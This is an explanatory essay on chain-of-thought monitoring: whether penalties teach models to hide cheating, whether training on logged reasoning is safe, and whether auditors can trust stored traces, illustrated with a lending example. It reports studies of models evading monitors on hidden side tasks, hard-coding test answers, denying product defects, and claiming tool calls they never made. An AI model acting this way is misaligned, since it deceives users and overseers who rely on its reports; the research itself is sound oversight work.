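A penalty can only produce clean traces if the model can change what it writes while doing the same work. In March 2026 this looked difficult. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Controllability, the share of traces that complied, ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent.

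The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them their reasoning was being monitored raised compliance only slightly. Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both reduced that control. In one 7-billion-parameter model, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI cautioned that obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is only a proxy for evading a monitor.

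That reassurance lasted about six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Forkast, a news site, reported at the time that controllability had risen from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

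Other models have shown smaller shifts in the same direction. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained only to control the style of its reasoning became harder to monitor, even when nobody asked it to hide anything. The Astra result gives developers who are considering penalising traces more reason for caution than the 2025 experiments did, since a model with more control over its reasoning can presumably learn sooner to cheat while its traces look clean.

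### Can training make reasoning more faithful?

If training can weaken the connection between a chain-of-thought and an answer, it might also be able to strengthen it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes that whatever matters in the prompt should reach the answer through the chain-of-thought rather than directly.

Like Barez and colleagues, they require a trace to be complete and to have a causal effect on the answer. They express completeness as I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that someone who has read the trace (C) learns almost nothing more about the answer (A) from the prompt (P). They also require the trace to be sufficient, meaning that it leaves little uncertainty about the answer (H(A | C) is low). If a loan model uses the postcode without writing it down, its trace is incomplete, because the application still helps someone who has read the trace to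 predict the decision.

Jia and colleagues tested four ways of encouraging the indirect path. All four leave the reward alone and change how the software then updates the model, so the model has no judge of its reasoning to satisfy. FACT, the most elaborate method, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during each update and trains the model to cope with this, which weakens shortcuts that run directly from the prompt. A simpler method, CoT Gradient, lets only positions in the trace contribute to the update.

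In one experiment, each arithmetic problem came with a professor's guess that was right 75 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention the guesses substantially more often, and CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

The results for code repair are harder to interpret. Under every method, including ordinary training, models learned to pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected answers, and only about 32 per cent of solutions passed the hidden tests. FACT, CoT Gradient and one other method made the table of hard-coded answers much more likely to appear in the trace. But in the paper's worked example, all three traces present the table as a corrected version of the program. A reviewer would learn from the trace what the model did,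 but the same table also appears in the answer. When a second model judged whether the traces revealed the shortcut, CoT Gradient scored best and FACT was less stable.

In the most relevant test, Jia and colleagues gave 1,000 problems with wrong hints to a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen no hints in training. With CoT Gradient, the model followed the hints about as often as after ordinary training, but roughly 90 per cent of the traces in those cases contained the hint. They did not report this test for FACT. They acknowledge that their methods mainly make shortcuts visible and do not reliably remove them, that their measures are diagnostics and not proof of what the model computed, and that nobody knows yet whether the results extend to frontier models or long tasks. A loan model trained this way might still defer to a branch manager's comment, but a monitor would have a better chance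 of noticing.

A second approach includes the trace in the reward and scores it on how informative it is about the output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) generate several traces and outputs for the same prompt. They compare the probability of each output given its own trace with its average probability across all the traces. If the first probability is 0.8 and the average is 0.2, the score before adjusting for length is log(0.8/0.2), or log 4. A trace that would fit any output equally well scores zero. The method also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, to discourage private codes.

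They applied it to a model that they had first trained to cheat on coding tasks and evade a monitor:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Genuine solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other solutions | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Rewarding longer traces alone raised the monitor's catch rate to only 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the gain. In a customer-support test, the model had learned to deny known product defects. After training, denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent of cases involving a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of the remaining denials, up from 39.5 per cent. These improvements are substantial, although the coding monitor still missed most of the cheats. Anwar and colleagues leave open how well the gains would last through further training or hold against a model that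 adapts to evade the monitor.

Direct penalties may also be useful. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a method that penalises hallucinated sentences in the reasoning of small models and improves answer faithfulness by 1.73 per cent over the best competing method. The gain is modest, and an answer can be better supported even if its trace does not show what determined it.

A blanket ban on training with reasoning would rule out some of these repairs. The evidence better supports a narrower rule against rewarding reasoning for how it reads. The Frontier Model Forum's advice not to train chain-of-thought to "look nice" is close to this rule. It makes an exception for training that leads to better outputs and actions, but read literally, that exception wouldn't cover training for monitorability itself.

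The Forum also advises developers to publish monitorability evaluations, to be prepared to reject changes that make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible, and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra has an opaque recurrent design that makes its traces much less legible, which is the kind of trade-off the Forum warned about. Given this design, Astra's lower monitorability can't be attributed only to pressure on its reasoning. The Forum describes all of this advice as one consideration among many.

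### A bank or hospital that tunes its own model

Deployers that rent a hosted model can't grade its raw traces, but they inherit the results of the provider's training. One of the three areas in Anthropic's accident was office-related tasks, which are close to the work a bank would want done. A deployer that tunes an open-weight model has full control of the reward, so it can repeat the laboratories' mistakes.

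None of the experiments above used loan files or patient records. The closest in scale used models of about 7 billion parameters, which an organisation could plausibly tune on its own machines. They suggest that keeping a training run small offers little protection if every attempt is subject to the penalty, since on one task concealed cheating returned within a few hundred steps. Redwood's worry that very rare pressures add up over trillions of tokens matters much less at this scale.

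The lender might create this problem by rewarding its model for agreeing with its underwriters' past decisions, which happen to follow postcodes closely, while penalising any trace that mentions a postcode. The model would then earn a moderate reward for deciding on income and debts alone, and a higher one for deciding by postcode as long as the trace discusses only income and debts. A hospital would create the same incentive if it trained a triage model to match past urgency ratings and penalised traces that mentioned a patient's insurance.

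Baker and colleagues could count how often the model cheated by restoring the original tests. A bank has no equally simple way to check whether a refusal was right, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. But it can measure the postcode's influence without relying on the trace, by rerunning the application with a different postcode. It can then penalise the model when the decision changes, rather than when the trace mentions the postcode. Other details in the file may stand in for the postcode, so the bank would have to vary those too.

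Redwood's check on graders is just as practical for a small organisation. The bank can replace the trace with unrelated text, keep the decision the same and confirm that the reward doesn't change. It should also be careful about shortening traces to save money. When Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, its monitorability score on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after 200 steps. Later training recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the token savings.

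## Can logged reasoning safely be used as examples for training?

A developer can also train on traces without scoring them. The lender's server may hold thousands of old decisions, each with the reasoning the model generated before deciding, and the lender could use them as worked examples for its next model. The risk here comes from what the examples contain, since there is no penalty to teach the model to hide anything.

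### From log to training example

The lender collects past cases and keeps those with accepted outcomes, such as cases where an underwriter agreed or the borrower repaid. It then trains a model to reproduce the reasoning and the decision from the application. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes such a dataset as a list of questions, each with an answer and a trace from a reasoning model. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the usual filter, in which a developer samples several attempts at each problem and discards the incorrect ones.

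During training, software measures the probability p that the model gives to each token of the stored text:

loss = −(sum of log p over reasoning tokens) − (sum of log p over answer tokens)

Training on logged text reduces the model's loss on that text, which makes the model more likely to produce it. If a trace runs to 1,950 tokens and the decision to 50, reasoning makes up 97.5 per cent of what the model learns to reproduce. A filter on outcomes checks only the decision, which is the remaining 2.5 per cent.

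Some developers check the reasoning too. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for physical-world agents such as robots, the developers sampled four attempts per question and had a second model score each trace for coherence, repetition and grounding in the image. This removes obvious nonsense, but it also favours reasoning that looks thorough. In Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment, such reasoning hid more cheating from the monitor.

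### A correct refusal for a bad reason

The applicant in the loan example is over the lender's 43 per cent cap on debt payments and should be refused. In one trace, the model might calculate this and refuse. In another, it might refuse because the address is in an area with many defaults. The underwriter agrees with both refusals, so the filter keeps both traces.

Suppose 40 logged refusals relied on the applicant's postcode, and 30 of those applicants were over the cap anyway. The filter removes the 10 wrongful refusals and keeps the other 30. Relying on the postcode led to a wrong refusal in a quarter of the original cases but in none of the filtered ones, so filtering makes a bad reason look reliable. A model trained on the filtered set may wrongly refuse someone from the same postcode whose payments are 38 per cent of income.

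Correct answers with faulty reasoning are common enough to matter, at least on hard problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on computer-generated school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step. Correct answers nearly always came with valid traces on problems like those in training, but 31.6 per cent of correct answers had invalid traces on the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training.

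More than half of those invalid traces failed because a step used the wrong quantities, even though the grammar and arithmetic were correct. A loan model might similarly take the right figure from the wrong line of a payslip. The problems use arithmetic that wraps around at 23, which makes lucky matches more likely than with ordinary numbers, so the rate probably wouldn't carry over to loan files. But the problem occurred even though every trace in the training data was valid and nothing rewarded concealment.

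### Honest answers that taught cheating

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, an experiment posted on the Alignment Forum, tested whether training on reasoning can do harm when every answer is acceptable. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which counted as cheating. When the prompt also told the model to pass the tests even by special-casing, it cheated 28 per cent of the time.

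The researchers then built a training set without any cheating. They drew ten attempts per problem, selected honest ones and used a second model to remove any remaining cheats. A manual check caught two or three more, leaving 146 examples. Although the code in these examples did not cheat, the model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, said it intended to pass the tests in 32 per cent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 per cent. In one trace, it considered a workaround for the faulty tests before returning the correct function.

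Finally, they trained the model on these examples with the instruction removed, so the reasoning appeared to respond to an ordinary request. On new problems of the same type, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. Training on honest examples with the instruction left in reduced cheating. Training data can therefore have a harmful influence even after screening that correctly judges every final answer.

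It is less clear that the reasoning carried this influence. A model can pass a trait to a related model through data with no visible connection to it, an effect known as subliminal learning. To check for this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But for every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation. Training on the code alone would be a further test. Several readers proposed it, and the lead researcher agreed in the discussion of the post that it would be valuable.

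The researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today. But a lender could easily recreate the set-up. For example, its January prompt might tell the model to be cautious about certain districts. In June the lender might delete that line, then train a new model on the traces from January's correct decisions. Those traces would still discuss the districts, so the new model would learn to raise them without being told to.

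### Other risks in the logs

A lender that rents a hosted model has no readable raw traces to train on. It could instead have a model write a rationale for each past decision. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rationales from final answers, but calls the result a proxy for the original reasoning. Because the model already knows the decision, it can write a coherent argument about income for a refusal that an underwriter based on something else.

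Knowing the right answer doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning either. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct answer and tested how well they found faulty steps in a solution. Having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the models wrote the reasoning themselves, knowing the answer improved all four models' scores on one of four datasets and had no consistent effect on two of the others. Ling and colleagues warn that developers who train on model-written traces may pass flaws like these on to the next model.

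Privacy is a separate problem. A trace about a loan or a patient may repeat names, debts and diagnoses, and may add guesses about the person that appear nowhere else in the file. A language model can memorise parts of its training text and later reproduce them. Deleting the log after training does not remove what the model has memorised.

Past decisions also carry past bias. If underwriters used to refuse applicants with career breaks more often, a filter that counts agreement with underwriters as success will keep those refusals in the training data. Leaving out the reasoning won't fix this, because a model can learn the pattern from the decisions alone. Traces make it worse by supplying respectable language for it, such as "insufficient stability of income". *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) used fine-tuning on reasoning to reduce bias, but its traces came from reading-comprehension questions,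 not from an institution's own past judgments.

Harmless-looking reasoning data can also have side effects. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematical, logical and common-sense reasoning generally made models worse on tests of harmful behaviour. There were exceptions, including one small model that improved by 4 to 5 per cent on one of the tests.

### Why developers train on reasoning anyway

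Training models to imitate reasoning has produced large gains in accuracy. An early example is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), from 2022. Researchers had a model generate reasoning for problems with known answers, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. For problems the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there, so the method has included reconstructed rationales from the start.

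*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) credits this family of methods with substantial gains in mathematics and logic. Intermediate steps can teach a model a procedure that works on other problems, whereas a final answer shows only whether the model succeeded. The paper adds that the methods' contribution is hard to isolate, partly because model scale also affects performance. But STaR uses the same filter as the lender, so it would not remove reasoning that reached a correct refusal based on a postcode.

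Step-by-step human grading was meant to close that gap. In 2023, OpenAI had people mark each step of mathematical solutions as right or wrong and trained a model to predict their marks. When that model was used to choose among solutions, it picked correct answers more often than a model trained only on final results. Graders can reject a bad step that happens to lead to a right answer, but they cannot tell whether a valid step influenced the answer. If a lender's graders mark down every mention of a postcode and the lender trains on their marks, the lender recreates the penalty that taught models to cheat while keeping their written reasoning clean.

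Later reasoning models have also relied less on step-level grading than its early results suggested they would. Puduppully and colleagues note that the published training methods for two prominent models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, mainly reward correct final answers and do not grade individual steps.

Distillation is now the strongest practical argument for using stored traces. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* reports that smaller models can reach competitive performance just by imitating a large reasoning model's traces, without costly reinforcement learning. Keeping only the traces with correct answers may even discard useful material. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected traces scored 50.0 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 43.3 per cent for one trained on the 421 traces with correct answers. However, the gap is only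 two of the competition's 30 problems, and the first model had more than twice as many traces to learn from.

The reasoning traces that improve accuracy most aren't necessarily the easiest to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models on four kinds of trace and asked 100 people to rate how interpretable the traces were. Training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces gave the best accuracy, but people rated those traces the least interpretable. In a related experiment, training on deliberately incorrect traces paired with correct answers did not consistently reduce accuracy.

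Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces from unrelated problems, a technique that *Beyond Semantics* (2025) had used with mazes. The model still answered 82 per cent of familiar problems correctly, mostly because it did well on the short ones, but it never produced a valid trace. On problems longer than those in training, its accuracy fell to between 16 and 18 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that always answering zero would have scored. A model trained on the proper traces scored between 58 and 83 per cent. Training on meaningful reasoning therefore helps with long problems, but higher accuracy on short ones is poor evidence that a model has learned sound reasoning.

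Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches models safety rules through imitation. The developer generates responses with the rules in the prompt, keeps those that a judge model rates as following the rules, and trains on the reasoning and answers with the rules removed from the prompt. OpenAI reported that its models became better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. During the reinforcement learning that followed, OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge to avoid directly rewarding or penalizing it.

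*Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming* notes that deliberative alignment includes context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a missing instruction were still there. The perfect-labels experiment did the same with a bad instruction. The conference version, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reports that the technique can also prevent harm. When researchers generated responses under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour and trained models on them under prompts that permitted it, the models did not learn to special-case faulty tests or overwrite the code that graded them.

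This is good evidence that training on reasoning can improve behaviour, and a total ban would give up that improvement. It is weaker evidence that the training makes the stated reasoning honest. A model trained to cite the lender's rule before each decision may follow the rule more often, but it may also learn to cite the rule when something else decided the case.

### Training on decisions and corrections

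The lender could instead train on material that someone can check. For each case, it would keep the application as it stood, the payslips and rule version cited in the decision, the final decision, any verified outcome such as repayment or a successful appeal, and any correction by a reviewer. If an underwriter overturned a refusal because the model had ignored regular overtime, the training example would pair the original file with the corrected decision and the underwriter's note.

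The training input must contain only what was known on the day of the lending decision. If it also includes the borrower's later repayment, the model will learn to rely on information it won't have when the next application arrives. The lender can still use the repayment to decide which answer to teach.

*CoEvoke* (2026) applies this approach to teams of AI agents working on software and reasoning problems. Its 4,567 logs contain public messages, tool results, feedback, revisions and outcomes, but no hidden reasoning. The researchers turned the logs into decision records, each pairing the information available at one decision with the action the model should learn. They trained the models that review work on these records and left the models that solve the problems unchanged.

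Normal logs contained very few corrections. In one set of 1,197 tasks, reviewers gave feedback in 0.33 per cent of normal runs. When the researchers planted a recoverable error or withheld a fact, the rate rose to 99.75 per cent. They then trained one reviewing model on normal logs and another on logs with planted difficulties, using the same tasks and the same number of records. On a set of planning problems, the team succeeded 35.38 per cent of the time with the first reviewer and 42.12 per cent with the second.

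A lender whose underwriters approve nearly everything the model recommends would face the same shortage. It could add test files with known errors to their work and train on the corrections, which would also show whether the underwriters were checking. The evidence is indirect, because CoEvoke did not compare its reviewers with any trained on hidden reasoning, and planning problems have known correct answers, which most lending decisions lack.

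### How much accuracy is lost without the traces?

Two comparisons from 2026 address this more directly. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 to answer questions using tools for finance, supply chains, research projects and music. One version learned to reproduce the tool calls, the final answer and a written rationale. The other learned only the tool calls and answer, because the rationale's tokens were masked (left out of the loss). Both could still reason before answering.

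| | Before training | Rationale masked | Rationale included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model: gave an answer | 41.0% | 59.5% | 35.0% |
| Smaller model: matched the figures | 5.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Larger model: gave an answer | 53.5% | 86.0% | 17.5% |
| Larger model: matched the figures | 5.9% | 8.3% | 6.4% |

Leaving the reasoning out of the training target did no harm here, while including it made the models finish considerably less often. Ouajdi and colleagues suggest this may be because a model wrote the rationales after the tool calls had run. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against training on reconstructed rationales than against training on original traces. Accuracy was low throughout, with fewer than one in ten reference figures matched.

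Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, compared masking with distillation on chemistry questions and found that the better method depended on the model. Qwen3-8B reached 44 to 47 per cent accuracy with masking and 55 per cent when trained on traces from GPT-5 mini. Nemotron-7B did better with masking, reaching 51 to 56 per cent, compared with 49 per cent when trained on the traces. These are small models tested on 256 questions at a time, and nobody has published the same comparison for loan or hospital decisions.

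Twist and colleagues also found that leaving reasoning out carelessly can do harm. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B in the ordinary way, on answers with no reasoning and no masking, accuracy in chemistry rose to between 50 and 57 per cent, but the models stopped producing usable traces for those questions because the training had taught them to answer without reasoning. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B still reasoned 60 per cent of the time and was right in 98 per cent of those cases, but its overall accuracy was 80 per cent.

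In those cases, a lender's live monitor would have no trace to read. Masking the empty reasoning section largely prevented the collapse in most of the models, but Olmo-3-7B still broke off its reasoning partway under every method and did worst when trained on another model's traces. Accuracy on the lender's own files might not reveal the loss, so anyone who trains on decisions alone should count complete traces before and after training.

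## Can an auditor rely on a stored reasoning trace?

An auditor usually reviews a decision long after it was made. Suppose an applicant who was refused a loan complains, and the lender gives the auditor the application, the decision letter and the model's raw trace. The auditor has to use these records to work out what happened.

### What an audit record needs

An auditor needs an authentic record, meaning one that nobody has changed since it was created. The record should also be complete, attributable to a known writer, and made at the time rather than reconstructed later. The auditor should be able to check it against something the writer did not control.

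Most of these requirements come from ordinary auditing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies auditing standards to AI systems. Auditors check separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the record covers every event. Before accepting an audit, they also ask whether they can obtain the evidence.

Zhao and colleagues add that an organisation must make its claim specific before anyone can check it. "Our model checks every applicant's credit file" is too vague. A checkable version might cover all refusals in March under version 3 of the lender's policy. It would list the records that could confirm or refute the claim and who writes each one, and define a breach in advance. The auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

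A lender might keep a raw trace, a reasoning summary or a tool log, which lists the actions a model took through other software, such as database lookups.

| Requirement | Raw trace | Reasoning summary | Tool log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Yes, if sealed at once | Yes, if sealed at once | Yes, if sealed at once |
| Complete | Has all the reasoning text, but may omit what decided the answer | May drop steps or be blank | Only if it covers every call, with inputs and results |
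| Attributable | To the model | To the model that wrote the summary | To the software that made the calls |
| Made at the time | Yes | Yes, if saved with the reply | Yes |
| Open to checking | Only the facts it quotes | Only by someone who holds the raw trace | Yes, if the other party keeps its own log |

A seal is a digital signature or a hash, which is a short code computed from a text so that changing the text changes the code. It proves that a trace is the original text, but not that the text is true. For most hosted models, the lender's auditor can't even read the raw trace, because the lender holds only an encrypted copy.

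The last requirement is the hardest to meet. An auditor can compare an income figure in the trace with the payslip, but then the payslip is the evidence. To check whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached its decision, the auditor would need the model's activations or new experiments on the model.

### "I checked the credit file"

A trace could contain the line "I checked the credit file and found two missed payments" even if the model never received the file. The model may have requested the file, received an error and made up the missed payments, or it may never have requested the file at all.

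Zhao and colleagues prove that if two possible histories would leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, any sound rule that uses only those records must return "undecidable". In their formal model, an AI agent may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. Language models do report actions they did not take, so the auditor's position is worse than in that model.

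*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) shows how a model can report the result of an action that was never carried out. The researchers' software was designed for a model to request an action, wait for the result and then answer. In 462 of 469 failed runs in which proprietary models made no tool call, the model wrote the request and the final answer together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the action, so the result in the answer was only the model's prediction. Across 13 models, fabricated tool use occurred in between 0 and 42.5 per cent of the runs with wrong answers. The rate depends heavily on the software. One model made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs in this set-up and 93.5 per cent in another.

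A model can also make things up after a real request fails. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced models to call a tool that always returned unusable data. In 14.1 per cent of responses, the model either stated a value the data couldn't support or declined with an invented excuse. When the model had to write whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered, the rate fell to 0.87 per cent. This fix takes little effort, although the lender's software could record the failure itself.

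These tests were designed to expose the problem, so they don't measure how often it occurs in lending. The problem also occurs in ordinary-looking work. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), two experts reviewed ten responses and confirmed that all ten falsely reported running a computation.

A sufficiently detailed tool log is better evidence than the line in the trace. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In the loan case, such a log would show that the model requested a credit file, but not whose file or whether it arrived. The credit bureau's log could confirm both. Neither log would show whether the file affected the decision. To test that, the lender would have to change the file and run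 the application again.

### Who wrote the log?

Tool logs have their own weakness because the software running the model usually writes them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept only a log that the same software wrote and could add to but not edit.

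Sealing a log doesn't guarantee that its entries were accurate when written. Dai and colleagues made one coding agent's software falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The log's hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the one before, passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, replies were missing from 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs, though the logs still looked orderly.

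Dai and colleagues caught such gaps by having separate software record the traffic between the agent and the model, along with the processes the agent started. They compared this record with the logs and found 64 of 66 planted alterations in one test, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but the principle suits lending well because a credit bureau already keeps its own record of each request. Nobody outside the model can keep such a record of its reasoning, and even a provider's copy of the trace only confirms which words the model generated.

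### When the auditor has the right answer as well

An auditor might still hope to judge a trace by reading it closely alongside the facts. Li and colleagues tested this under favorable conditions in their study of security flaws. They gave the AI judges the reference answer as well as the code and the model's work.

Three open-weight models analysed pieces of code, deciding whether each had a security flaw, what kind it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A person familiar with security analysis had graded the same analyses without seeing the jury's verdicts.

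For DeepSeek-14B, the jury's accuracy was 0.42 (25 of 59 analyses), below the 0.53 it would have scored by always answering "correct". The jury was especially poor at rejecting incorrect analyses. Across all three models, it rejected only four of the 34 analyses that the human grader marked incorrect, calling 27 partially correct and three fully correct. When Li and colleagues told the jury to demand quoted evidence from the code for every condition of a flaw, it became too strict and accepted almost nothing as correct.

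In one case, a model wrongly flagged a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its reserved space can hold. The program measured a text, reserved room for two copies and then copied it twice. According to the model's explanation, a hidden null character, which marks the end of a text, would make the program measure the text as too short and reserve too little room. But the copying functions stop at the same null character as the measuring function, so they copy only what was measured. For a text of length n, the program reserved 2n + 1 bytes, exactly enough for two copies and an end marker. The jury unanimously accepted the explanation, but two human reviewers rejected it.

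The humans were more consistent, but far from perfect. Li and colleagues gave a second expert the same material as the jury and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two experts scored 0.56 with each other, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them.

The sample deliberately over-represented cases that an AI monitor had got wrong, so these error rates are probably higher than an auditor would see in ordinary work. A second jury, with models from three companies, did better when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest. It was right 71 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-14B, against a baseline of 53 per cent, although one juror returned usable votes on only 15 of the 59 analyses. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 to do better. A better juror would help an auditor spot false statements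 about the code, but would not show that the trace reflects what decided the answer.

In a second study, Li and colleagues asked a monitor whether a professor's supposed opinion had changed a model's answer. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule based only on the final answer. The monitor's perfect score therefore wasn't evidence that the trace had helped.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight of a model's reasoning should publish a short "licensing statement". It would list the property claimed, the material examined, and each link between the evidence and the conclusion. Each link is either tested and supported, tested and unsupported, or assumed. The conclusion cannot be drawn if any link is tested and unsupported, and it is conditional on any links that are assumed.

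The claim that the trace shows why the model refused this applicant requires a link between the model's computation and its trace. A lender that rents a hosted model can't inspect the model's activations, so it would normally have to mark that link as assumed. It doesn't need the link to claim that the applicant's payments were over the limit. The standard would not make traces more reliable, but it would stop the lender from using evidence that the payments were over the limit to support a claim about why the model refused.

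### Does displayed reasoning make people too trusting?

A human auditor or loan officer brings a different risk, because a fluent explanation may persuade them whether or not it is right. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Participants made their own decision about each candidate, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned money for correct decisions.

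In the second half of the experiment, the participants also knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job. This was the most important of three factors, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with extensive reasoning. Shortening the reasoning therefore did little to reduce its influence, so reasoning summaries may have the same problem.

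The extra information raised participants' accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Part of this gap may have arisen because reasoning slightly improved accuracy even without the extra information, which left less room for improvement. The task was also artificial, with a formula deciding who should be hired. Still, a loan officer who knows something about an applicant that the model does not may benefit less from that knowledge after seeing the model's reasoning.

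*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examined wrong answers directly. High-school graduates judged AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the question | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
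| Answer and raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Their figures don't support this for raw traces, which raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be chance. The better result for arguments on both sides needs the same caution.

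A third experiment is more relevant to auditors because it tested whether people notice errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a moral judgment with step-by-step reasoning and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants noticed planted contradictions 69 per cent of the time and invented details 66 per cent of the time, but missing steps only 39 per cent of the time. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of sound explanations. They were less likely to notice errors when the tone was confident. Their trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict.

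The participants were online workers reading about moral dilemmas, and a trained auditor might well do better. But omissions are hard to notice in any document, and in the experiments with planted hints, traces often omitted what had influenced the answer. An auditor reading a refusal that never mentions the underwriter's note can't tell from the text that the note influenced it.

These experiments show that displayed reasoning can make people defer to a model, but they do not show that raw traces reliably make people accept more wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. That finding is a reason to give the auditor the payslip and the credit file.

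### The right score for the wrong reasons

There is a good argument for reading traces anyway. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI reasoning, describes a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat whose doctor needs his stroke-risk score to decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner. The score has eight rules, which add points for age, sex and conditions such as heart failure, hypertension and diabetes. The man scores 2, with one point for hypertension and one for diabetes.

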